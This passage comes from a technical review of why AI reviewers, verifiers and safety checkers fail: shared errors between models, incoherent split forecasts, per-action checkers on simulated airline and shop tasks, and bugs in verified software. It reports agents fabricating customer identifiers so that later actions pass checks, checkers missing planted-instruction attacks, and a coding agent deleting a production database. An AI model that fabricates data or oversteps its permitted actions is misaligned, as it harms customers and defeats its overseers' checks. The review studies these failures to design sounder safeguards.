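The original calculation for the refund agent assumed that 10% of proposals are wrong and that the reviewer approves 10% of the wrong ones, which gave a 1.1% chance of a wrong payment. If the shop measured that 10% miss rate on errors its testers invented, the reviewer might miss 90% of the errors the proposing model actually makes, because it misreads the policy in the same way or relies on the same incomplete records.

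The chance that a proposal is wrong and gets approved is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the earlier equation becomes

p = 0.09 + 0.01p,

which gives p = 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%. With no reviewer at all it would be 10%. The shop is paying for a second model call on every refund and preventing fewer than one wrong payment in 100. A miss rate of 50% would give 5.3%.

The 90% here is an illustration, not the figure Bhardwaj and colleagues measured. Their figure is the share of troubled missions on which both agents failed, and neither agent had the job of finding the other's mistakes. A model may well detect an error in a finished proposal that it would have made when writing one. Direct evidence on reviewing is less extreme. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between the defects found in different reviews by the same model.

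To find its own number, the shop needs someone to determine, without relying on either model, which of the proposing model's real proposals were wrong.

### Shared errors in other studies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often make the same mistakes. In the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

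Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. They also found that pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even after adjusting for company and size. When they used one model's answers to grade another's, the grading model gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Panels of judges suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

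k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of equally accurate, independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so in some of these errors the judges agreed with a minority of people. The same pattern appeared when judges chose the better of two answers.

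In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

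Combining models sometimes works. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a system in which several models read the hazard codes of chemical substances and vote. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single model, and the remaining one occurred after a server error removed one of the voters. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B never failed on the same run, though about three shared failures would be expected if their errors were independent. This is weak evidence that their errors are unrelated, because there were only seven substances. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if those substances were random.

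In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much it helps to follow the usual advice and choose a reviewer from a different model family. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for cross-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%).

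This follows from the formula for joint failure, in which the rate depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation, so a more independent but less accurate reviewer may not lower the rate. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far bigger difference than that between families. It seems better to choose a reviewer by its measured miss rate on the writer's errors than by who made it.

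### Bounds that do not assume independence

Some guarantees need no assumption about how failures coincide. Suppose a task has four stages that must all succeed, each with a success rate of 95%. If no two stages ever fail on the same task, some stage fails on 20% of tasks and the whole succeeds on 80%. If all four always fail together, the whole succeeds on 95%. The truth must lie somewhere between 0.80 and 0.95, and the product, 0.815, is near the bottom of that range. For m stages with success rates p₁ to p_m, the general rule is

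max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p_i.

These are the Fréchet bounds, the tightest possible using only the separate success rates. They are often too wide to be useful. If each of the four stages succeeds on 75% of tasks, every task could fail at one of them, so the lower bound is zero. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of one model checking another, with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both would be wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but on up to 5% if they were not.

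Narrower bounds require information about how the agents behave together. Bhardwaj and colleagues obtain them by linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. For four agents, it works as follows:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks and record who succeeds. There are 16 possible patterns of success and failure.
2. Treat the probability of each pattern as an unknown. None can be negative, and they must add up to 1.
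3. For every single agent and every pair, count how often all its members succeeded, and put a confidence interval around the result. The intervals must be wide enough to hold all at once with 95% confidence.
4. Among all the sets of 16 probabilities that fit these intervals, find the one that makes "all four succeed" least likely. Its probability for that pattern is the guaranteed floor.

The true probabilities fall within the intervals at least 95% of the time, and whenever they do, the floor cannot exceed the true success rate. This holds regardless of how the failures depend on each other.

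The researchers applied this method to 717 missions in which four copies of one model worked on the same tasks. Using results for single agents and pairs, they calculated that all four agents would succeed on at least 24.55% of missions. Adding results for the four groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.16%. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.3% of missions.

Because these agents all ran on the same missions, one could also count their joint successes directly, which gives a 95% floor of about 0.50. The linear program is worth using when nobody has run the full system but there are joint measurements of smaller groups of its agents. It becomes impractical for large systems because each additional agent doubles the number of patterns. The floor applies only to the models, arrangement and mix of tasks in the data.

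### Why more data does not rescue a wrong model

An analyst might try to get a sharper answer by fitting a statistical model of the dependence between agents. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that each agent's result depends on one shared influence, such as the difficulty of the task, and one private influence, both following bell curves. The analyst fits the model to the measured rates for single agents and pairs, then uses it to calculate the chance that all the agents succeed.

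Success rates for single agents and pairs may not determine how often three agents all succeed. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks and every pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The fitted model predicts that all three succeed on 39.2%. However, the first agent's successes include the 46.5% of all tasks on which it and the second agent both succeed, and the 46.5% on which it and the third both succeed. Because both sets fall within the same 60% of tasks, they must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of all tasks. The true rate could be as low as 33.0%, and more data on single agents and pairs could not distinguish that from 39.2%.

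Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated the 33.0% case and computed a 95% lower limit from the fitted model, repeating this 200 times for each sample size. Such a limit is correct if it is at or below the true rate, which should happen in about 95% of repetitions. It was correct in 36% of repetitions with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. Larger samples narrowed the margin of error around 39.2%, which is above the true rate, so the limit eventually settled above the true rate too. When they simulated data that followed the model, the limit was correct 94% to 96% of the time. The linear-programming floor was correct in all 1,600 simulations.

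Researchers can make simulated data as difficult as they like, so it matters whether real language models behave this way. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Gaussian statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Another type of statistical model, designed to allow for more joint failures, predicted only 2.6%.

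With 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and every model would also appear to fail a problem whose answer key is wrong. Still, the error is in the dangerous direction. The rate at which all models fail also limits the accuracy of any vote or any method of picking the best model, because none of them can return a right answer that no model gave.

Running the whole system end to end avoids these difficulties, but a team can mislead itself if it keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a test based on betting that stays valid however often the team checks. To show that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, the team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and issues a certificate if the score ever reaches 20. If the chance of success on each run is at most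 80%, whatever happened on earlier runs, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A system that never fails earns the certificate after 26 runs. The certificate describes the record up to that point, and in one check the software correctly kept it in force through 340 failures in a row, so the team still has to monitor whether the system has got worse.

### Forecasts that are sensible separately and impossible together

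Errors that two models share are hard to spot because the models agree. Contradictions are easier to spot, since they reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find some shared errors. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses the error if both models answer yes only to the second question, because each model's answers are then consistent.

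Components that are each consistent can also contradict one another. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives an example in which an agent has to determine which sector will produce the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026. The agent asks each of four models a yes-or-no question about a different sector, and each model receives only its own question.

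| Sector | Model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 |
| Model developers | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 |
| Applications | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 |
| Anything else | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 |

Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.50. If the agent were willing to bet at these odds, someone could sell it a ticket on each sector for a total of $2.50 and have to pay out only $1, on the winning ticket.

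A set of forecasts is coherent if some assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes would produce it. Kotawala considers agents that, like this one, take each forecast from a single component. M⊠ is the set of combined forecasts in which each component's part is coherent, and M* is the set of combined forecasts that are coherent as a whole. Kotawala proves that coherent components always produce a coherent whole if and only if M* = M⊠, meaning that no rule connects questions belonging to different components.

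If a rule connects outcomes assigned to different components, some forecast r belongs to M⊠ but not to M*. When each component outputs its own part of r, every part is coherent, but the agent combines them into r, which is incoherent. Averaging would avoid the problem if every component forecast every outcome coherently, because an average of coherent forecasts is coherent. But each model would then have to answer every question, which splitting up the work was meant to avoid.

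### How often it happens

To see how common the problem is, Kotawala randomly divided groups of related questions among the four models. Each model's own forecasts for a group were first adjusted to be coherent, so any remaining violation came from combining them. There were 1,876 groups:

| Questions in the group | What coherence requires | Incoherent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen | The forecasts add up to 1 | 94% |
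| An event and its opposite | The forecasts add up to 1 | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no more likely than their sum | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | "A and B" is within the Fréchet bounds | 33% |

Many of the violations were small, and stronger models made them smaller but no rarer. With a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average distance from the nearest coherent forecast fell from 0.118 to 0.072 (the distance in the start-up example is 0.75), but 97.8% of the groups with several outcomes were incoherent. The problem also remained when a single model, Claude Haiku, answered all the questions in separate runs. Between 22% and 60% of the average distance was left, depending on the type of group.

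These experiments were mostly simulations of how an agent might divide its work. In a small test closer to real use, a language model chose which specialist should answer each question and what to tell it. Its choices halved the average distance compared with random assignment, but all 20 groups were still incoherent.

### Repairing the forecasts

Replacing the combined forecast with the nearest coherent one fixes the inconsistency. When the forecasts should add up to 1, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each. In the start-up example the excess is 1.50, so each forecast falls by 0.375, giving 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. If the true probabilities satisfy the rule, the repaired forecast is always at least as close to them as the original, measured by squared distance.

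The repaired forecast can still be a poor one. The repair cuts infrastructure from 39% to 1.5%, whereas dividing every forecast by 2.50 would leave it at about 16%. Both results are coherent, and the theorem doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. The repair can also reduce accuracy if the rule itself is wrong. For "A or B" groups, it made the forecasts slightly less accurate on average, though this could be chance. Kotawala attributes the drop to a few questions whose recorded outcomes broke the rule.

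Prompting language models to fix the problem worked less reliably. Giving the specialists web search results did not improve 20 of 30 groups. Giving them the other outcomes reduced the average distance from coherence, but 53% of groups were still more than 0.05 away. After a further model call combined the answers, 15% were still above that level. The comparison favours the mathematical repair, which receives the rules in exact form, while the models have to infer them from text. A strong reasoning model that could query the specialists repeatedly produced coherent forecasts in all 200 cases, but it used nearly seven model calls per outcome instead of one.

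The repair is valuable mainly where a program acts directly on the raw forecasts. Kotawala simulated bettors who spread their money across the outcomes in proportion to the agent's forecasts. On 1,252 bets with a single winning outcome, the repair raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.168, which corresponds to a typical payoff about 18% higher. (The paper's headline figure of 0.115 also includes bets without a single winner, counted as zero.) For bettors whose method already corrected incoherent forecasts, the gain was 0.006, with a confidence interval that included zero.

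The refund shop could easily build such a program. One model call reads the courier's records and estimates a 70% chance that a parcel arrived. Another reads the customer's message and estimates a 60% chance that it didn't. If the agent closes a complaint when the first number is above 50% and pays a refund when the second is, it will do both. A check for incoherence would catch this, but only if someone has programmed in the fact that the two questions are opposites. If components exchange ordinary text instead of labelled numbers, the program first has to work out which statements constrain each other, a problem that Kotawala leaves open.

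## Experiments on blocking unsafe actions one at a time

Many agents include a checker that examines each action just before it runs and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this keeps whole tasks safe in *The Verifier Tax*, using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. They report that a checker stopped up to 94% of the rule-breaking actions that agents proposed, but the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings.

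### The Verifier Tax experiment

A language model played the customer, while the agent used tools to look up and change records. The agent had to follow rules such as verifying the customer's identity before changing a booking. The researchers compared three designs:

- **Tool-Calling** has no verifier. One model proposes actions, which run immediately.
- **Triad** uses the same model three times per turn, to plan, to propose an action and to verify it against general guidelines.
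- **Triad-Safety** adds the airline's or shop's rules to the verifier's prompt.

After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal ran anyway. The researchers tried each design with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. They ran each combination three times, for 2,970 episodes in all.

An episode is a success if the final database matches the correct one. It contains a violation if the agent skips the identity check, makes an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, or uses made-up data. This gives three measures:

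- The success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that succeed.
- The safe success rate (SSR) is the share that succeed without a violation.
- The unsafe success rate (USR) is SR − SSR.

Suppose the refund shop's agent handles 100 requests and 30 end with the right records, but in 24 of those the agent never checked who the customer was. Then SR is 30%, USR is 24% and SSR is 6%. The other 70 requests may include wrong payments, which none of the three rates counts. If a checker turned all 24 unsafe successes into refusals, the shop would be safer, but SSR would still be 6%.

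These are the results, with the success rate first and the safe success rate second:

| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

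With a verifier, safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings, but it was already between 0% and 2.6% without one. Verification left safe success about the same or raised it slightly, so the table does not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "enforcement reduces SSR".

### What the 94% counts

The paper's introduction and conclusion describe the 94% figure as a share of episodes. The results section defines it as the probability that the verifier stops a rule-breaking proposal before it runs, and reports 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The figure is therefore a share of proposals, so three rejections in a row count as three interceptions even if the agent then breaks the rule through an action accepted by default.

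It also seems to leave out many violations. With a verifier, about 140 of GPT-OSS-20B's 690 shop episodes ended in unsafe success, so at least that many violations got through. If those were only 5.9% of the total, the verifier must have stopped more than 2,200 others in this setting alone. The whole study, with both models and both domains, recorded only 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections, over 95% of which were a single rejection.

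Made-up identifiers probably explain the gap. When a customer would not give their details, the model sometimes invented details and searched for an account with them. Sah and colleagues attribute over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop to made-up data. The verifier's prompt required it to approve every identity search, because searching is how an agent finds out who the customer is. Once a search returned an account, later actions could look authorized. The check relied on identifiers coming from the customer or the shop's records, but nothing in the system ensured that they did.

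The study by Dantas and colleagues doesn't establish its explanation that agents invented identifiers because the verifier had blocked the legitimate route. Its main example comes from a run without a verifier, and safe success was also near zero in runs without a verifier.

### How much depends on the design

Letting the third rejected proposal run had little effect. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier reached that point, and only one of them succeeded. Counting that episode as a failure barely changes the results.

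Using the same model to propose and verify actions may matter more, since two copies of a model often make the same mistakes. Sah and colleagues did not test a verifier based on a different model, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also acknowledge that the verifier judged each turn separately and kept no lasting record of safety-relevant facts, such as where an identifier came from.

The models were also weak at the tasks themselves. Their overall success rate never exceeded 28.7%, and safe success can't be higher than overall success. In a separate test in the shop, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns only increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and allowing up to 80 turns didn't raise it further.

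The paper reports that GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate after an intervention was 21% on airline tasks and close to zero on shop tasks. The shop figure is based on only three safety rejections, none of which led to success. Both rates count unsafe successes as recoveries. Across all episodes with a verifier, those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with neither and 7.7% for those with both. A rejection alone therefore doesn't seem to have caused many tasks to fail.

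The "tax" in the title refers to extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, but they also had a planning step, so verification accounts for only part of the increase.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from one study of one simulated domain, with no confidence intervals for the main figures. They found no study replicating those figures. Experiments with stronger models and a different kind of checker have produced much better results on similar tasks.

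### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer when given the same action and records. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested Agent-C on τ-bench. One of its rules allows an agent to open an order only after a successful customer lookup, and only if the order belongs to the customer found. When the model proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

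Other researchers used τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) translates the policies into logical rules, which its monitor, FORGE, checks before each action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses four small handwritten checks.

| Study | Model | Domain | Success without checks | Success with checks |
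|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline and shop | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5 | Airline and shop | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three models | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three models | Shop | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |

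The figures from Kamath and colleagues count only tasks completed within the rules, so they are the closest to a safe success rate. They are far above 5%, which suggests that checking actions one at a time does not in itself make safe success rare. The models, checks and definitions of a violation all differ, so the comparison isn't a replication. For example, Agent-C's lookup rule doesn't require the customer to have supplied the email address used in the search.

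Blocking an action can improve success because some tools make forbidden changes without returning an error. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without producing an error. A block prevents the change and can lead the agent to try something else. A second set of runs reproduced GPT-4o mini's improvement, but nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 test. The checks did not improve success on eight shop tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes.

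Deterministic checks can also be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls their checks blocked with the correct solutions. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written policies into rules and found that many of the rules were defective. For example, the model turned "Authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user, including the tools needed for authentication. Simple automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the shop rules.

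With the remaining rules in force, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer record-changing calls overall, 116 instead of 353, but its task success did not fall.

To guard against made-up identifiers, NOMOS's checks accept facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements. In a simulated bank, a rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. Across 288 attempted attacks, no money reached the attacker's account. In eight cases, the agent sent the payment to an account already in the history, which the rule allowed.

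By contrast, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes some of the limits that the checks use. The system accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 trials, mostly because the model left out a limit on the amount or the records involved. None of these drafts led to a completed unsafe action.

Similar checks work outside customer service. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that examines shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The program does not judge what the user wanted, so it can allow a valid command that does the wrong thing.

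### When blocking single steps protects the whole run

A check on each action can guarantee a rule for the whole run under conditions that Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, states precisely. As in circular assume-guarantee proofs, every violation of the rule must happen at a definite step, and nothing later can undo it. The checker must also be able to tell, from the history and the proposed action, whether the next step would be that one. The argument is short:

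1. Before the agent has done anything, no rule has been broken.
2. If the history so far obeys the rule, the checker allows the next action only if the longer history obeys it too.
3. If the checker blocks the action, nothing happens and the history stays as it was.
4. The history therefore obeys the rule after every step, whatever the model proposes.

"Never refund a purchase twice" meets both conditions if the checker has access to every earlier refund. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes a payment, the checker can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. It can't undo the payment after allowing it, but blocking it may stop a run that would have obeyed the rule. Ray proves that a deterministic checker can enforce a rule without ever interfering with compliant runs only if the rule meets both conditions.

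Palumbo and colleagues add that, in a real system, this requires every relevant action to pass through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives to be accurate. The refund made by telephone violates the second requirement, as do the made-up identifiers in τ-bench. A monitor that enforces an assumption from an assume-guarantee proof has the same two requirements.

If the checker sometimes misses violations, the risk grows with the length of the run. Suppose each proposal breaks the rule with probability q, the checker misses a share β of those violations, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one violation in H steps is

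1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

A checker that catches 94% of violations (β = 6%) still has about an 11% chance of letting at least one through in 20 proposals (H = 20) if 10% of proposals break the rule (q = 10%). If every proposal breaks the rule, the chance is 71%.

It is doubtful that independence holds here, because a block changes what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 tasks containing planted instructions, with and without a checker based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack succeeded only without the checker in 29 cases and only with it in 22. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but error rates measured without a checker can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked.

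### Avoiding harm and finishing the task

An agent that does nothing obeys every rule that a checker can enforce by blocking actions. Guaranteeing that an agent obeys such rules therefore doesn't ensure that customers get the refunds they are owed. In another of Ray's experiments, a checker based on a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

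Finishing safely depends on what the agent does after a block. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same check repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts. *ActPlane* (2026) reports a test of three common kinds of checker on 190 recorded runs. The test also counted whether the agent went back to following the rules after a block, and the outcome was right in only 45% to 49% of cases.

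An agent that can't find a permitted action should be able to stop and say so. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) built an agent that declines to answer when it runs out of retries. On ten difficult questions, it answered eight correctly and declined the other two, while versions without checks answered none. The test is too small to show how often this would work, but for the refund shop, declining is better than letting a rejected payment through. Staff can still pay a refund that the agent declined, whereas money sent to the wrong person may be hard to recover.

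## Failures observed in verified software and in deployed agents

Failures in working systems can reveal faulty assumptions that experiments miss, because experiments mostly test assumptions that researchers already doubt. The record of such failures is longer for conventional software with machine-checked proofs than for agents, and it shows fairly precisely where the proofs stopped applying.

### Bugs in three verified systems

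Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three systems keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server stops. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement such protocols, and the systems' developers had used machine-checked proofs to rule out these mistakes.

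The researchers read the code and documentation, worked out what each proof assumed, and tried to violate those assumptions. They wrote a program that simulates network and disk problems, such as delivering a message twice or saving only part of a file before a crash. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 bugs, most of them in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

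| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang, and two gave wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report success wrongly, and one stopped the prover from running |

In one of Verdi's bugs, the shim layer read once from a client's TCP stream and treated whatever it received as a complete request. TCP, an internet protocol, may deliver a request in several pieces. If only part of the request had arrived, the server couldn't decode it and crashed. The verified code handled complete requests correctly, but it relied on the shim layer to supply them. The remedy is to store the pieces until the whole request has arrived.

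Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a client could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. The developers responded that the guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in the proof hold. This is true of the theorem, but UDP does not guarantee those properties.

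The specification bug in IronFleet concerned repeated requests. The server recognized them and carried them out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If the refund shop built its payment tool on such a server, the proof would not rule out paying one instruction twice. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the property they had proved differently.

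The worst tool bug was in a program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. It stopped reading after a line that reported no errors and missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, any code could pass verification, even code containing a plainly false statement. The researchers noticed the bug only because the prover's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. They found no errors in the parts of the tools that do the logical reasoning.

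The proofs did prevent the errors they targeted. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the three verified systems' protocol implementations. They also examined 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The absence of protocol bugs from the verified systems is still good evidence for verification, since a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake.

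IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three and no shim-layer bugs. The parts where the bugs occurred were usually only a few hundred lines long, so they are practical to test thoroughly. The researchers' tests for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Agents are harder to test this way because much of what passes between their components is ordinary text, and few developers have written down what each component may assume about it.

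### Labelling failures in multi-agent systems

When an agent system has no written contracts, researchers have to work out what went wrong from traces, the records of agents' runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 200 traces from seven frameworks in which several language-model agents work together. Most of the tasks involved programming, mathematics or using everyday apps, and the traces averaged over 15,000 lines. On the tasks for which the paper reports results, the systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%.

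Six annotators derived the failure types from traces, describing what went wrong in each and grouping similar descriptions until new traces produced no new types. Three of them then independently labelled the same five traces, but their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They rewrote the definitions, tried again on new traces, and eventually reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled traces using the finished list, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

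The final list has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of labelled failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly |

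A later version of the paper, with 1,642 traces, puts the shares at about 44%, 32% and 24%.

The labels don't support reading the middle category as the share of failures between components. Its largest type, at 14.0%, is an agent whose action doesn't match its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. The two types that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 2% of the total. But many verification failures also lie between components, because one part of the system relied on another to catch its mistakes. Adding those to everything in the middle category except the mismatched actions gives about 44%. The share of failures between components could therefore be almost any figure from under 2% to about 44%, depending on what one counts as an interface.

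The list of failure types also depends on how the systems were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private from one another. Some of the 14 types, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not occur in these systems, but new ones do, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has an ability it needs.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how the system is organized. Their experiments give this some support, since changes to the agents' roles and structure improved one system, ChatDev, by 15.6% without a new model, though it still failed often. The systems ran on models from the GPT-4o generation. Current models are far more capable, so the shares may well be different now.

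### Errors in runs that succeeded

Studying only failed runs cannot show which errors cause failure, because successful runs may contain the same errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 agent debates that ended with a wrong answer with 500 that ended with a right one. The agents answered questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, then read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds. Language models did most of the labelling, and the labels closely matched human judgements on a sample of 200 failed debates.

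Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the number of initial mistakes does not explain why some debates failed. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the agents recover from their mistakes. They are probably right, but the 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that make an early mistake and end with a wrong answer have, almost by definition, failed to recover.

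Their comparisons of different designs are more useful to an engineer. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting the agents search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly affect failures. Teams that used a single model had more trouble recovering, which fits the experiments in which copies of one model failed on the same tasks.

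*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller study in which annotators read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The annotators knew that each run had failed, so they may have spotted the evidence more easily than an agent would in the middle of the task.

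The same study found a failure that no label for a faulty agent could describe. In the hand-built part of one collection, 45% of the failed runs ended when the model provider's content filter caused a crash, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had produced. A filter may stop a model, and a harness has to return something, but this harness did not require the answer to come from an agent. A person who saw only the final answer would have blamed the model.

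### A database deleted through a valid request

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives an account from Railway, which hosted the database.

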